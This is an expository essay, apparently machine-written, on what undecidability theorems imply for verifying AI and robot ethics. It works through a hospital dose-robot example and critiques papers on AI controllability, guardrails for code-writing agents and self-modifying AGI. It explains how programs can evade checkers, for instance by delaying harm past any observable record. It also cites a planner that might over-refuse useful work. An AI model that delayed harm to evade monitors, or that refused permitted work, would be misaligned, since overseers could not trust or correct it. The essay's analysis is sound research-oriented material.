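Fox treats containment the same way. A program might write a secret to its memory, erase it, and give a harmless output. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, so whether a machine is contained depends on more than its output. He accepts that Rice's theorem applies if one defines containment purely by output, as he thinks Alfonseca and colleagues do.

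Fox's Proposition 4 correctly states that some syntactic traits are undecidable, but his proof has a gap. For each number n, he considers the trait of having n states and stopping on every input. He supposes, for contradiction, that this trait is decidable for every n, and infers that a single program H can take n as an input and answer correctly for all n. This does not follow, because there could be a separate checker for each n without any one procedure that handles them all, as with the tables for Franco and Gershenson's relay. If all the machines use the same alphabet, for example, only finitely many have n states (apart from differences in labelling), so a finite list decides the trait for each n. Fox lets the alphabet vary, which blocks this counterexample but does not repair the inference.

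A simpler trait, "stops on empty input and has an even number of states", proves the proposition. It is syntactic because adding an unused state to a machine changes whether the number of states is even, but not what the machine computes. It is also undecidable, because a test for it could be used to decide whether any machine stops on empty input. If the machine has an odd number of states, one would add an unused state before applying the test.

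### Does a time limit make moral machines checkable?

Fox is right that one cannot prove a time-bounded trait undecidable by citing Rice's theorem, but a direct reduction may still work. We can build one from the switch software in Englert and colleagues' Proposition 10. Consider the trait of stopping within 1,000 × (n² + 1) steps on every input of n bits and never ordering a double dose. This trait is time-bounded, so it is syntactic. Let A be the switch software, changed to order a double dose instead of issuing the switch command, and to skip its simulation when the input is too short for the simulation to finish within the limit. Then A has the trait exactly when the program it simulates never stops, so a checker for the trait would decide the halting problem.

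The same approach works for containment, at least if containment means that a certain secret string never appears in memory. One can run T using an encoding that cannot contain the secret, then write the secret if T halts.

Fox suggests that Theorem 8 might one day show that being moral is undecidable, but it cannot do so if his conjecture is true. The theorem applies only to traits whose semantic part is not empty. The semantic part of any time-bounded trait is empty, because every program in the trait has slower equivalents that exceed the limit. A proof about moral machines would then have to use a reduction like the one with A.

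Some time-bounded traits are decidable. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, however long the input is. A program that keeps to this limit can read at most 100 symbols, so a checker can try every input up to that length and see whether the program finishes on time and what it orders. The limit in Fox's bus example is also fixed, but it allows one second for each decision, and a bus makes thousands of decisions a day. If the bus's program keeps memory between decisions, it can spread a long computation over many of them, drive well for years, and then steer off the road when the computation finishes, without ever exceeding the limit. The robots that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen describe work under this kind of limit, and their theorem shows that the robots' conduct is still undecidable.

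Their model also weakens Fox's reason for calling morality syntactic. It represents a robot's behaviour as a sequence with one action per cycle, so the timing of each action is part of the behaviour. If a bus decides too late, its sequence shows it doing nothing for several cycles as it approaches the edge. A description that classifies this sequence as unethical is therefore based on behaviour. Fox's point about energy use is harder to account for in the model, because two robots can have identical sequences and use very different amounts of energy.

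Computer scientists have also extended Rice's theorem to some traits that depend on how a program works. Andrea Asperti proved in 2008 that, under weak assumptions about how complexity is measured, a non-trivial property is undecidable if any two programs that compute the same function with similar complexity either both have it or both lack it. "Runs in polynomial time and never orders a double dose" is a property of this kind. In 2021, Paolo Baldan, Francesco Ranzato and Linpeng Zhang generalised the theorem further to cover features such as conditions that remain true throughout a run. These results narrow Fox's objection, but they cannot cover every syntactic trait because some are decidable.

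### Agents with a fixed budget

The opposite mistake is to apply Rice's theorem where a resource limit has removed the programs that its proof needs. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no procedure can decide whether an agent has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Although the paper is not about ethics, its definition of AGI includes keeping to constraints such as safety rules, and the same argument would apply to ethical descriptions if it were valid.

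Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget. Candidate agents must stay within the budget, which limits their computation, memory, practice, time and use of external tools. Whether an agent qualifies as AGI depends on its behaviour, and Majumdar assumes that some agents qualify and others do not. The paper concludes from Rice's theorem that whether an agent qualifies is undecidable, and a lemma in an appendix extends this to every non-trivial behavioural property of such agents.

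The lemma is false if the budget is fixed. For a particular task, the property "the agent's first action is to call a nurse" depends only on behaviour, and some agents have it while others lack it. One can decide it by running the agent on the task until it acts or uses up its budget. If the agent makes random choices, one can go through every sequence of choices that the budget allows. Rice's proof fails here because r has to run T for as long as T takes, which can exceed any fixed budget, so r is not one of the candidates.

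The conclusion about AGI also fails if the budget covers the whole interaction and observations and actions come from finite alphabets. Agents that stay within the budget can then behave in only finitely many ways. A checker could identify an agent's behaviour by running it on every possible history, then look up the verdict in a finite table. So every behavioural property of these agents is decidable, including Majumdar's version of AGI, although someone would have to fill in the table correctly and the runs might take impractically long. Undecidability can return if the budget grows with the length of the input, as it does for the switch software, or if it resets every cycle while the agent's memory keeps growing.

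## Which ethical requirements can be confirmed and which can only be refuted

No checker can decide any of the ward robot's three rules for every program. A log can still prove that the robot gave a second dose too early, but no log can prove that it will never answer a call. The word "undecidable" doesn't distinguish between these rules. For an undecidable rule, there may be a procedure that confirms compliance for every program that complies, or one that confirms a violation for every program that breaks the rule, but there can't be both.

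In a November 2026 preprint, Pérez-Acle works out when such a procedure exists. His short proofs are correct under his definitions, though his result for confidentiality depends on exactly what counts as a difference between two reports.

He also restates confirmability in terms of certificates. A class of programs is confirmable exactly when every member has a certificate and no other program does. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time, though the search for one may never end. For a robot that breaks the dose rule, the certificate can be a number of steps, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the early dose.

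### Compliance and breach for the three rules

Each rule divides programs into those that comply and those that don't, which makes six classes. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 implies that only one class, the programs that break the dose rule, is confirmable.

One can confirm a breach of the dose rule by running the program and waiting for the early second dose. This works for a single fixed run, the case for which Pérez-Acle states his prohibition. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) extends the result to programs that do something harmful on at least one input. For these programs, one can run a few steps on the first few inputs, then more steps on more inputs, and so on, so that an endless run on one input doesn't prevent the others from being checked.

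For the other five classes, Pérez-Acle uses reductions from the question of whether a program T runs forever, which is not confirmable. (T here comes with its input already fixed.) For each class, he constructs a program that belongs to the class exactly when T runs forever. On the ward, the five programs work like this:

- Compliance with the dose rule: the robot runs T in the background and gives a double dose if T stops. It complies exactly when T runs forever.
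- Compliance with the duty to answer calls: before answering call number n, the robot runs the first n steps of T. If T stops within those steps, the robot never answers another call. If T stops at step 5,000, the robot answers 4,999 calls and ignores all the rest. If T runs forever, it answers every call.
- Breach of the duty to answer calls: the robot runs T before it answers anyone, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, so it breaks the duty exactly when T runs forever.
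- Compliance with confidentiality: the robot runs T and then publishes the patient's diagnosis. If T runs forever, it publishes nothing whatever the diagnosis is, so it complies.
- Breach of confidentiality: if the patient is not infected, the robot publishes "stable" at once. If the patient is infected, it runs T first and then publishes "stable". The two reports are the same if T stops. If T runs forever, one report never appears, and its absence reveals the diagnosis.

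The proof about complying with the duty depends on an unlimited number of calls. If the robot had to answer only one call, the hospital could confirm compliance by waiting for the answer, but it still could not confirm a breach.

The proof about breaching confidentiality depends on counting a missing report as a difference. If the hospital objected only when two reports gave different values in the same place, one could confirm any breach by running the program with both diagnoses until the mismatch appeared. But that rule would allow a robot to reveal infections by staying silent about them.

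The proof also works only if the observer cannot see a clock. If the rule required both reports to match minute by minute, the late report would be a breach that anyone could confirm. This stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it forbids the robot from taking longer over one patient's report than another's. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a different observer would change how hard confidentiality is to check.

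### What a finite record can settle

Theorem 2 explains these results and covers every other rule about visible behaviour. Let Obs(p, n) be the record of visible events when program p runs on input n. A finite pattern β gives a finite list of events β(n) for each input n, and the list is empty for all but finitely many inputs. A program p extends β if, for every n, the record Obs(p, n) begins with the list β(n). Let C be a class of programs that depends only on these records. Pérez-Acle proves that C is confirmable exactly when there is a set B of finite patterns, which a machine can list one after another, such that

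C = {p : p extends some β in B}

A class of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can list finite records such that any program matching one of them is in the class, and every program in the class matches at least one. For the class of programs that break the dose rule, the list contains every finite record in which a second dose comes too early.

If B exists, a procedure can confirm membership by comparing the program's behaviour with more and more of the patterns in B and answering yes when it finds a match. It is harder to prove that every confirmable class has such a B. Pérez-Acle does this by showing that a confirmable class must have two features.

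Further behaviour cannot take a program out of a confirmable class. Suppose it could, so that p is in the class, and q does everything p does and then something more that puts it outside. We can then write a program r that acts like p while running any program T in the background and, if T stops, carries on as q would from that point. Then r is in the class exactly when T runs forever, because it behaves like p if T never stops and like q if T does. A procedure that confirmed membership in the class would therefore confirm that T runs forever, which no procedure can do for every such T.

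Every member must also have some finite part of its behaviour that would qualify by itself. Suppose p is in the class, but no program that shows only a finite part of p's behaviour is. Let r be a program that acts like p but does nothing more that is visible once it detects that T has stopped. On input n, r runs at least n steps of T before doing anything visible. If T stops, r therefore does something visible on only finitely many inputs, and only finitely many things on each, so it is outside the class. If T runs forever, r behaves like p and is in the class. Again, confirming that r is in the class would confirm that T runs forever.

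A finite record cannot confirm that a robot complies with the rule against double doses, because even a robot with a perfect record could give a double dose next. It also cannot confirm a breach of the duty to answer calls, because a late answer would cure the breach, just as a missing report can turn up late. Compliance with that duty cannot be confirmed either, because a finite record covers only finitely many calls.

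The Rice–Shapiro theorem is the older form of this result and concerns the functions that programs compute. If a class of functions is confirmable, a function belongs to it exactly when some finite part of the function, meaning its values on finitely many inputs, also belongs. For example, "outputs 0 on input 7" is confirmable because a single value settles it, but "stops on every input" is not, because no finite number of values is enough. Pérez-Acle replaces a function's values with a record of events, so his version also covers robots that never stop.

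Rice's theorem follows. If a property were decidable, the programs with it and the programs without it would both form confirmable classes. One of these classes contains the program that never acts. Every program extends that program's empty record, so the class would have to contain every program, and the property would hold for all programs or for none.

### Counting "for all" and "there exists"

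Theorem 1 gives the duty and confidentiality the same result, but logicians can measure how much harder they are than the dose rule by using the arithmetical hierarchy. It classifies a question by the "there exists" and "for all" phrases placed in front of a condition that a procedure can always check in finite time, such as "the robot has given an early second dose by step t". The level depends on which phrase comes first and how many times the two alternate. A question with only "there exists" is at level Σ₁, and one with only "for all" is at level Π₁. "There exists … for all" gives Σ₂, "for all … there exists" gives Π₂, and so on. Several phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, because a single number can encode several numbers. The confirmable questions are exactly those at level Σ₁, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains. The number that "there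 exists" refers to serves as the certificate.

| Rule | What compliance means | Level of compliance | Can one confirm compliance? | Can one confirm a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one particular call | There exists a t such that the robot has answered by step t | Σ₁ | Yes | No |
| Never give a second dose within six hours | For all t, the robot has given no early second dose by step t | Π₁ | No | Yes |
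| Answer every call | For all calls n, there exists a t such that the robot has answered call n by step t | Π₂ | No | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the diagnosis | For all entries in either report, there exists a t by which the other report has the same entry in the same place | Π₂ | No | No |

A definition gives only an upper limit on a rule's level, since a complicated definition may have a simpler equivalent. Pérez-Acle proves that these rules have no simpler equivalent. A Π₂ question has the form "for all n, does there exist an m such that Q(n, m)?", where Q is a condition that one can always check. For any such question, one can program a robot to respond to call number n by trying m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and to answer the call once Q(n, m) holds. The robot answers every call if and only if the answer to the question is yes. Checking the duty to answer every call is therefore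 at least as hard as answering any Π₂ question, and some Π₂ questions have no simpler form.

Checking confidentiality is at least as hard as checking the duty to answer every call. For any robot p, we can write a second robot that publishes "ok" forever if the patient is not infected. If the patient is infected, the second robot simulates p and goes through the calls in order, publishing "ok" when p answers a call and only then moving to the next. The second robot keeps the infection confidential exactly when p answers every call, because only then are its reports the same in both cases.

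The Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, illustrates the second level. It concerns sequences that start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve the current number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that every such sequence eventually reaches 1. Suppose a robot receives call number n, computes the sequence starting from n, and answers once the sequence reaches 1. The robot answers every call if and only if the conjecture is true.

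Pérez-Acle mistakenly suggests that the Collatz conjecture could replace Goldbach's in his example of a program that does harm if it finds a counterexample. Anybody can check a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture in finite time. But a Collatz sequence might grow forever without reaching 1, and a robot computing it would never determine that it had found a counterexample. The robot would therefore never give the double dose, so it would obey the dose rule even though the conjecture was false.

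The levels also show how much extra help a checker would need. If the hospital had a device that correctly answered every question about halting, it could decide the dose rule by asking whether a program that watches for an early second dose ever stops. Pérez-Acle shows that this device could not decide the duty or confidentiality. Those would need a stronger device that answers halting questions about programs that can consult the first device.

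According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the halting device can decide exactly the questions that one can answer by trial and error, with a procedure that may revise its guess but eventually settles on the right one. The hospital can check the dose rule this way. It guesses "acceptable" at first and changes to "unacceptable" if it sees an early second dose. Its last guess is always right, though it never knows that "acceptable" is its last guess. No such procedure can check the duty for every program. For example, if the hospital guesses "unacceptable" whenever a call is waiting and "acceptable" otherwise, it may switch between the two forever, even for a robot that answers every call.

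### Judging a single act

A single act can also fall at any of these levels, depending on which events its description mentions. Suppose the robot is about to give a patient a sedative. A finite record can confirm or refute "the patient consented beforehand", as long as the hospital logs consent.

The claim "This dose never leads to harm" covers an unlimited future. Suppose the dose also sends an order to the pharmacy's computer, which runs a program T and then releases a dangerous drug if T stops. The dose never leads to harm exactly when T runs forever. If the claim is false, waiting for the harm will refute it, but no general procedure confirms such claims whenever they are true. A recovery would confirm the claim "This dose leads to the patient's recovery", but no length of illness would refute it if recovery could still come later.

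This favours ethical descriptions based on what came before an act, such as a promise, a request or consent, over those based on everything that follows it. The advantage disappears when judging a program rather than a single act. "Every dose this program gives will follow consent" means that the program never gives a dose without consent, which is a prohibition. A robot can check its log for consent before each dose, but no procedure can confirm from a program's text that it always obtains consent, for every program that does.

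### Rewriting a rule so that compliance is confirmable

Based on Theorem 2, Pérez-Acle advises anyone who wants to be able to confirm compliance to write a rule that a program satisfies by visibly doing something. His examples are publishing a signed statement before acting and calling an audit routine on a particular input.

The hospital could require the robot to test its six-hour lockout and publish a successful result before it gives its first dose. The hospital can then confirm compliance by running the program until it publishes the result. The rule should apply to a fixed situation, since a finite record cannot cover infinitely many inputs. One way to fix the situation is to require the test at start-up, before the robot reads any signals from the ward, because the program then does the same thing whatever the signals are.

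The new rule omits the most important part of the old one, the ban on giving a second dose too early. No later event can remove a program from a confirmable class, so a robot that passes the test and then gives a patient two doses ten minutes apart still complies with the new rule. If the hospital added "and never gives a second dose too early", compliance would no longer be confirmable. The test is useful only if there is another reason to believe that a robot that passes will keep to the dose rule, such as an engineer's knowledge of how the lockout works.

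A patient's consent to an operation counts morally only if the patient understands what will happen and agrees freely. A hospital can confirm that a robot showed the patient a form and recorded a signature before operating. But the record would look identical if the patient had signed while confused or under pressure.

A deadline changes the duty differently, by turning it into a prohibition. "Answer every call within five minutes" forbids the robot to leave any call unanswered for longer than that, so one can confirm breaches but not compliance. Less moral content is lost here, and the new rule may be closer to what patients need, since an answer after a week is of little use. But an answer after six minutes is a breach even if the robot was saving somebody's life.

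Pérez-Acle mentions two alternatives to rewriting a rule: approving only some of the acceptable programs, or blocking forbidden operations while a program runs.

### Asimov's ban on injury and his clause on inaction

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics contains two requirements. A robot may not injure a human being, and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (from the 1942 story "Runaround", as quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*). Pérez-Acle treats the first as a prohibition and the second as a duty, like the duty to answer calls. He concludes that the second is the hardest part of the laws to certify.

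This conclusion depends on how one reads the clause. Harm happens at a particular time, and help that arrives afterwards is too late, so the clause seems to include a deadline. A breach would then be a definite event, in which someone the robot could have protected comes to harm. If the record shows that the robot could have prevented the harm, one can confirm the breach, and the clause is no harder to check than the ban on injury.

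But the record might not show a breach. Suppose a patient falls, and the question is whether the robot allowed the patient to come to harm. If this means that some other action would have kept the patient unharmed at all later times, no finite record of what actually happened settles the question. On this reading, neither compliance nor breach can be confirmed, so Pérez-Acle's conclusion holds, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

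Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, found a similar difference when they tried to build the law into software that plans its actions. They represented the ban on harm with a constraint called "dont-disturb". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of condition C that is true at the start remains true after each action. One of their examples forbids a program to delete any file that has no backup on tape. If a plan to free up disk space would delete such a file, the program must either back up the file first or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order.

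The planner can check an action against this constraint quickly by comparing each of the action's effects with it. This takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. This does not conflict with Theorem 1, because Weld and Etzioni consider finite plans in a world that the program knows completely, where every action has a predictable result and nobody else changes anything.

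They did not find a similar method for inaction. They considered extending the constraint to other people's actions, so that the program would try to stop them from violating it. But the program lacks information about other people's goals, so it might undo work that somebody is still doing. They also expected users to find the interference extremely annoying. They added that a program with incomplete information about the world might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

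The ban on injury also has a safe fallback that the clause on inaction lacks. If a hospital is unsure whether a robot will injure someone, it can switch the robot off to stop it giving doses. But the robot will then stop answering calls, which could allow harm through inaction.

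## Philosophical arguments about what the proofs show for actual machines

A hospital buying a robot needs to know whether that robot follows the dose rule, which does not require a checker that works for every program. The theorems show that every checker fails on some program, but not that this robot is unsafe or that nobody can prove it safe.

### One program or every program

Researchers at CSER point out that reasoning like that of Alfonseca and colleagues would seem to make every program unpredictable. Yet every day engineers predict what their software will do, and some have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians still prove theorems.

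*design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that takes two numbers a and b and runs a Turing machine T for a steps. The program returns a + b − 1 if T has stopped by then, and a + b otherwise. It adds correctly for all numbers exactly when T runs forever, so no procedure can determine, for every T, whether the program adds correctly. People can still build calculators because they need only one program that adds correctly and have no reason to choose this one.

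In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) cites Rice's theorem as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem, and he counts testing arbitrary programs for safety as one such sub-problem. But a designer looking for one safe program does not have to classify all the others, and Yampolskiy accepts this in theory. He writes that a program for playing noughts and crosses is easy to verify from its source code. He also agrees with safety researchers that they can design a particular AI instead of dealing with an arbitrary one, but he doubts that this will happen in practice.

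A related theorem does concern single programs. In any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check, there are programs that keep the dose rule but can't be proved to keep it. If every program that keeps the rule had such a proof, a computer could confirm compliance by going through all possible proofs in order, but Pérez-Acle showed that no procedure can confirm compliance for every such program.

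A robot could search the proofs of a consistent formal system in the background and give a double dose if it found a proof that 0 = 1. It would never find one, but if the system includes ordinary arithmetic, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the system cannot prove this. A stronger system can, but it cannot prove the same about a robot that searches the stronger system's proofs.

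### Building only what one can prove safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes that calling a friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. A designer can therefore write a program and its proof together, and discard any program they cannot prove correct. Chip makers do something like this for parts of their processors, since they cannot patch a chip after selling it. Engineers guide the proof, and a computer checks each step.

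A designer who works this way gives up the safe programs that cannot be proved safe. The robot that looks for a proof that 0 = 1 is one of these, and losing it does not matter. The theorems do not show whether any useful programs are lost as well.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend the idea to AI whose workings nobody understands. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can require the AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. On the ward, a neural network could choose doses by any method, but the dispenser would open only after checking a proof that six hours had passed since the last dose. This check would not require predicting anything about the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI itself to make such proofs easy to find, and they call this approach the only path that guarantees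 safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The plan suits the dose rule because a clock and a log are enough to check it. Proving that a dose will not harm the patient would require a formal model of the patient's body. Tegmark and Omohundro think that people can model physical and even social systems precisely. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that the guarantees of a similar proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, hold only if its model of the world is accurate, which is a lot to assume in open and changing surroundings. The objection is serious and would stand even if every question about programs were decidable.

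Yampolskiy doubts on practical grounds that safety-minded researchers will build the first AGI. A leading machine learning conference may attract more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop at most about 100, so he puts these researchers' chance of building it at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the figure rises to about 9%. He concludes that people will probably have to deal with an arbitrary AI after all.

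Here "arbitrary" has changed its meaning. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, so Rice's theorem does not make its safety unknowable. The question is whether anyone has proved it safe, and the people at the safety workshop may not have done so either. The developers of a neural network choose its training data and training method, but they do not write the resulting program themselves and can usually prove little about it. Yampolskiy may well be right that the first AGI will come without a proof, but the undecidability theorems are not evidence for this, and attendance figures are only weak evidence.

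### Agents that write and run code

The designer's reply assumes that the designer knows which program will run. Many AI agents now write and run programs, and their users can ask for almost anything. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) considers two rules for such agents: use only approved interfaces to other software, and stay within a refund limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check either rule for every program.

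*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves a version of Rice's theorem for the programs that a language model produces, and identifies a restriction that removes the problem. If every program stops within a number of steps computable from its text, a checker can run the program on a given input and see whether it does anything harmful. Restricting the format of the programs does not help if they can still compute everything they could before.

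A proof about the agent as shipped does not automatically cover the programs it writes later. But *Intent-Driven Computing* goes too far when it describes the gap between what governance systems promise and what they can prove as a mathematical consequence of undecidability. For example, if the company's payment system rejects any refund over the limit, the agent stays within the limit whatever code it writes. The ward robot's ten-line lockout works the same way.

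This solution works only if every forbidden action has to pass through a single place. A rule such as "write no program that helps anyone steal" does not meet this condition, because a customer can run the program on another computer. The rejoinder therefore succeeds for rules of this kind. The designer must then either demand a proof for each program the agent writes or restrict what the programs can do, and will reject some harmless programs either way.

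### Whether the limit binds people too

Englert and colleagues proved their result about the railway switch only for robot guards. They leave open whether people can do more than a Turing machine can, and their theorem about robots does not depend on the answer.

The argument for treating people and machines alike is that if a Turing machine could compute every verdict a person would reach about a program, then no person can judge all programs correctly, because no Turing machine can. Much of this argument holds even if the whole mind is not computable. By the Church–Turing thesis, the theorem also applies to a person who inspects code by following a step-by-step method, however ingenious.

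A human guard could escape the undecidability proofs only through an insight that no algorithm captures. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's theorem that people have such insight in mathematics, though most logicians reject the argument. Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, the guard would need an insight that never failed. For example, if a robot is programmed to give a double dose once it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the guard would have to know whether it will ever find one, which nobody now knows. A guard also reads only finitely many programs in a lifetime, so a machine with a long enough list could give the same verdicts.

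The theorems therefore provide no reason to prefer a human guard to a robot. There may be other reasons; for example, a court can punish a person. Yampolskiy predicts that society will not tolerate mistakes from a machine even if people make them just as often. That attitude may be reasonable, since a fault in one machine can recur in every copy, but it does not follow from undecidability.

### Passamonti's drone

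Massimo Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* argues that the halting problem separates machines from people. The argument concerns what Passamonti calls bottom-up machines, which infer their moral principles from data about human conduct. Such a machine must determine whether a proposed action has a moral property, such as permissibility, while staying consistent with its earlier commitments.

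In Passamonti's example, a military drone has three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. It has locked onto an enemy base when civilians gather nearby, apparently as human shields, and it must decide whether to abort. If its deliberation never ends, it will strike the base without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, since a moral agent must decide in all circumstances and in time. He says a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue.

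The halting problem rules out a checking machine that works for every drone, but it leaves open a proof that a particular drone always reaches a decision. Passamonti replies in effect that nobody can understand what a bottom-up machine has learned. That premise is separate from the halting problem, and it applies to people as well, since a human operator also learns moral principles largely from examples and no one can identify them by examining the operator's brain. A drone might also always reach a decision even if nobody could prove that it would.

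Passamonti's own requirement that the drone decide in time also means that the halting problem does not apply. Suppose the drone will reach the base in 30 seconds. Running its program for 30 seconds on given sensor readings shows whether it decides in time on those readings. An engineer could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the program has not finished after ten seconds. Passamonti might object that an abort by timer is not a real decision because it does not weigh the new information, but that objection is about how the drone decides, not whether its program stops.

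Many bottom-up machines need no timer. A typical neural network that turns a camera image into a command does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. Endless deliberation is a greater risk for some top-down machines, whose programmers write the moral rules in advance. If the rules are in first-order logic, a machine that tests whether an action is consistent with them may search forever, because no procedure can decide consistency in every case. Passamonti leaves top-down machines for later work and suggests that they may be more predictable, but his argument applies better to them than to the bottom-up machines he chose.

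He gives no evidence that human operators always decide. People freeze in emergencies, and an operator, like the machine, may still be undecided when the missile lands. Engineers can still learn from the example that a machine that runs out of time should not carry on with a strike by default.

### A ban, an excuse and a demand for proofs

Englert and colleagues draw conclusions for policy. They support a ban on autonomous weapons and say it would be best never to develop them. They warn that governments might abuse the theorem to excuse war crimes. They also propose rules for intelligent machines in general, including a registered legal custodian for every robot and a tamper-proof log of its actions. Producers would have to supply the software, its specification, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

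The theorem gives limited support to the ban. It refutes the claim that a weapon could always recognise the right choice when there is one. The case for a ban needs further premises, such as that weapons will meet the hard cases in practice, or that people would handle those cases better. Englert and colleagues have no theorem about people, so the second premise does not follow from their proof. Much of their case rests on the argument that a state could use untraceable weapons to commit crimes for which no one is held accountable. This argument does not depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

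They fear that a government whose weapon kills the wrong people could excuse the deaths as an unfortunate but provably unavoidable exception, which they rightly describe as a misuse of the theorem. In their military example, a drone inspects self-driving convoys for sabotage. No such drone can always avoid both firing on innocent convoys and letting malicious ones through. But a drone can avoid killing innocent people if it never fires, or fires only after finding a proof of sabotage, though it will then let some malicious convoys through. People must therefore choose which mistakes to risk, and they are responsible for that choice. A government that knew its weapon must sometimes fail has, if anything, less of an excuse for deploying it.

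The demand for proofs has the closest connection to the theorem. A regulator who receives only a program may be unable to determine whether it is safe, even with unlimited time. Checking a finished proof is a routine task that always ends, so it makes sense to leave the search for a proof to the producer. Whether to make proofs compulsory still depends on what they cost and how dangerous the machine is. A proof shows only that the software meets its specification. If the specification allows one answer to count for three calls, software that has been proved to meet it can still leave two patients unvisited.

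The theorem is also useful for judging advertisements. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* suggests asking students which products make claims that would require deciding a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs. One example is a company's claim that its scanner catches all malicious code and never raises a false alarm. A company may still be able to prove that its own pump never exceeds the maximum dose, because that doesn't require deciding the property for arbitrary programs.

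### Two arguments about alignment in general

Two papers from 2026 use undecidability to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment, meaning that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether anyone can verify that a fixed AGI is aligned, and whether a verified AGI will stay safe as it modifies itself.

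For a fixed system with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem. For finite hardware, he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. One can refute a false statement by finding a single finite counterexample, as with a breach of the dose rule. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one finite system is safe, but he argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. The quantifier objection applies here too, because people often prove a particular statement for every finite size, such as that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

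Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification uses a computable function Φ that takes a program and returns its next version. Theorem 7 states that, under certain conditions on Φ, no procedure can decide for every program whether it and its next version have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to this property. He then infers that no procedure can decide whether the next version is safe even when the present version is known to be safe.

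This does not follow, and his own example refutes it. There, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input, and Φ turns each program into a next version that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore unsafe, so a procedure that always outputs "unsafe" is always right.

A weaker claim is true, namely that even when a robot's present version obviously keeps a rule, no procedure can decide in every case whether its next version will. Suppose the present version of the ward robot gives no doses but stores the text of a program T, and Φ replaces it with a robot that runs T and gives a double dose if T stops. The next version breaks the dose rule exactly when T stops, and no procedure can decide that for every T.

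Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a system can be certified as permanently safe only if it has stopped changing its behaviour. But suppose a robot rewrites its scheduling software every night and cannot alter the lockout that enforces its dose rule. Its behaviour keeps changing, yet an engineer can still prove that every future version will obey the rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limits on self-modification can avoid his theorem, though he thinks they sacrifice generality.

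Another of his results concerns verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if it passes. For any such verifier, he constructs a series of systems that behave well on every input the verifier examines and badly on all the others. This is a fair warning about testing, but he is wrong to add that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way. An engineer who reads the ten lines of the lockout can reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a deployed system ever fails is an empirical question.

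Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where it is defined, and that solving it would not be sufficient. His case for the second claim includes undecidability and results showing that other verification problems are decidable but very slow to solve. He describes these as worst-case results and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. He argues that worst cases still matter because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult situations.

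That defence confuses two kinds of worst case. A hospital wants its robot to behave well in the worst situation that can arise on the ward, so it needs one program to behave well on every input. The undecidability theorems concern the worst program that anyone could submit to a checker. A guarantee can cover every input to the hospital's robot without covering any other robot.

Großmann's other arguments do not depend on the theorems. One is that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Another is that individually aligned systems can cause harm together. Suppose two dispensing robots on the same ward keep separate logs, and each has a complete proof that it never gives a patient two doses within six hours. A patient could still get a double dose by receiving one dose from each robot, ten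 minutes apart.

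## Bounded horizons, their cost and their measured errors

A program can defeat the dose rule's checkers because it can run for any number of steps before giving the early second dose. The hospital could therefore ask only whether the robot gives a second dose too early within its first T steps. The hospital chooses T, called the horizon, in advance.

### Checking the first T steps

A horizon of T steps makes all three of the robot's rules decidable. To check the dose rule on a given input, a checker runs the program in a simulator for T steps and looks for an early second dose. For confidentiality, it runs the program twice, once for each diagnosis, and compares what the robot has published by step T. For the duty to answer calls, the hospital must also choose a number of calls, and the checker tests whether the robot answers each one within T steps. Every simulation ends, so the check always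 produces a verdict.

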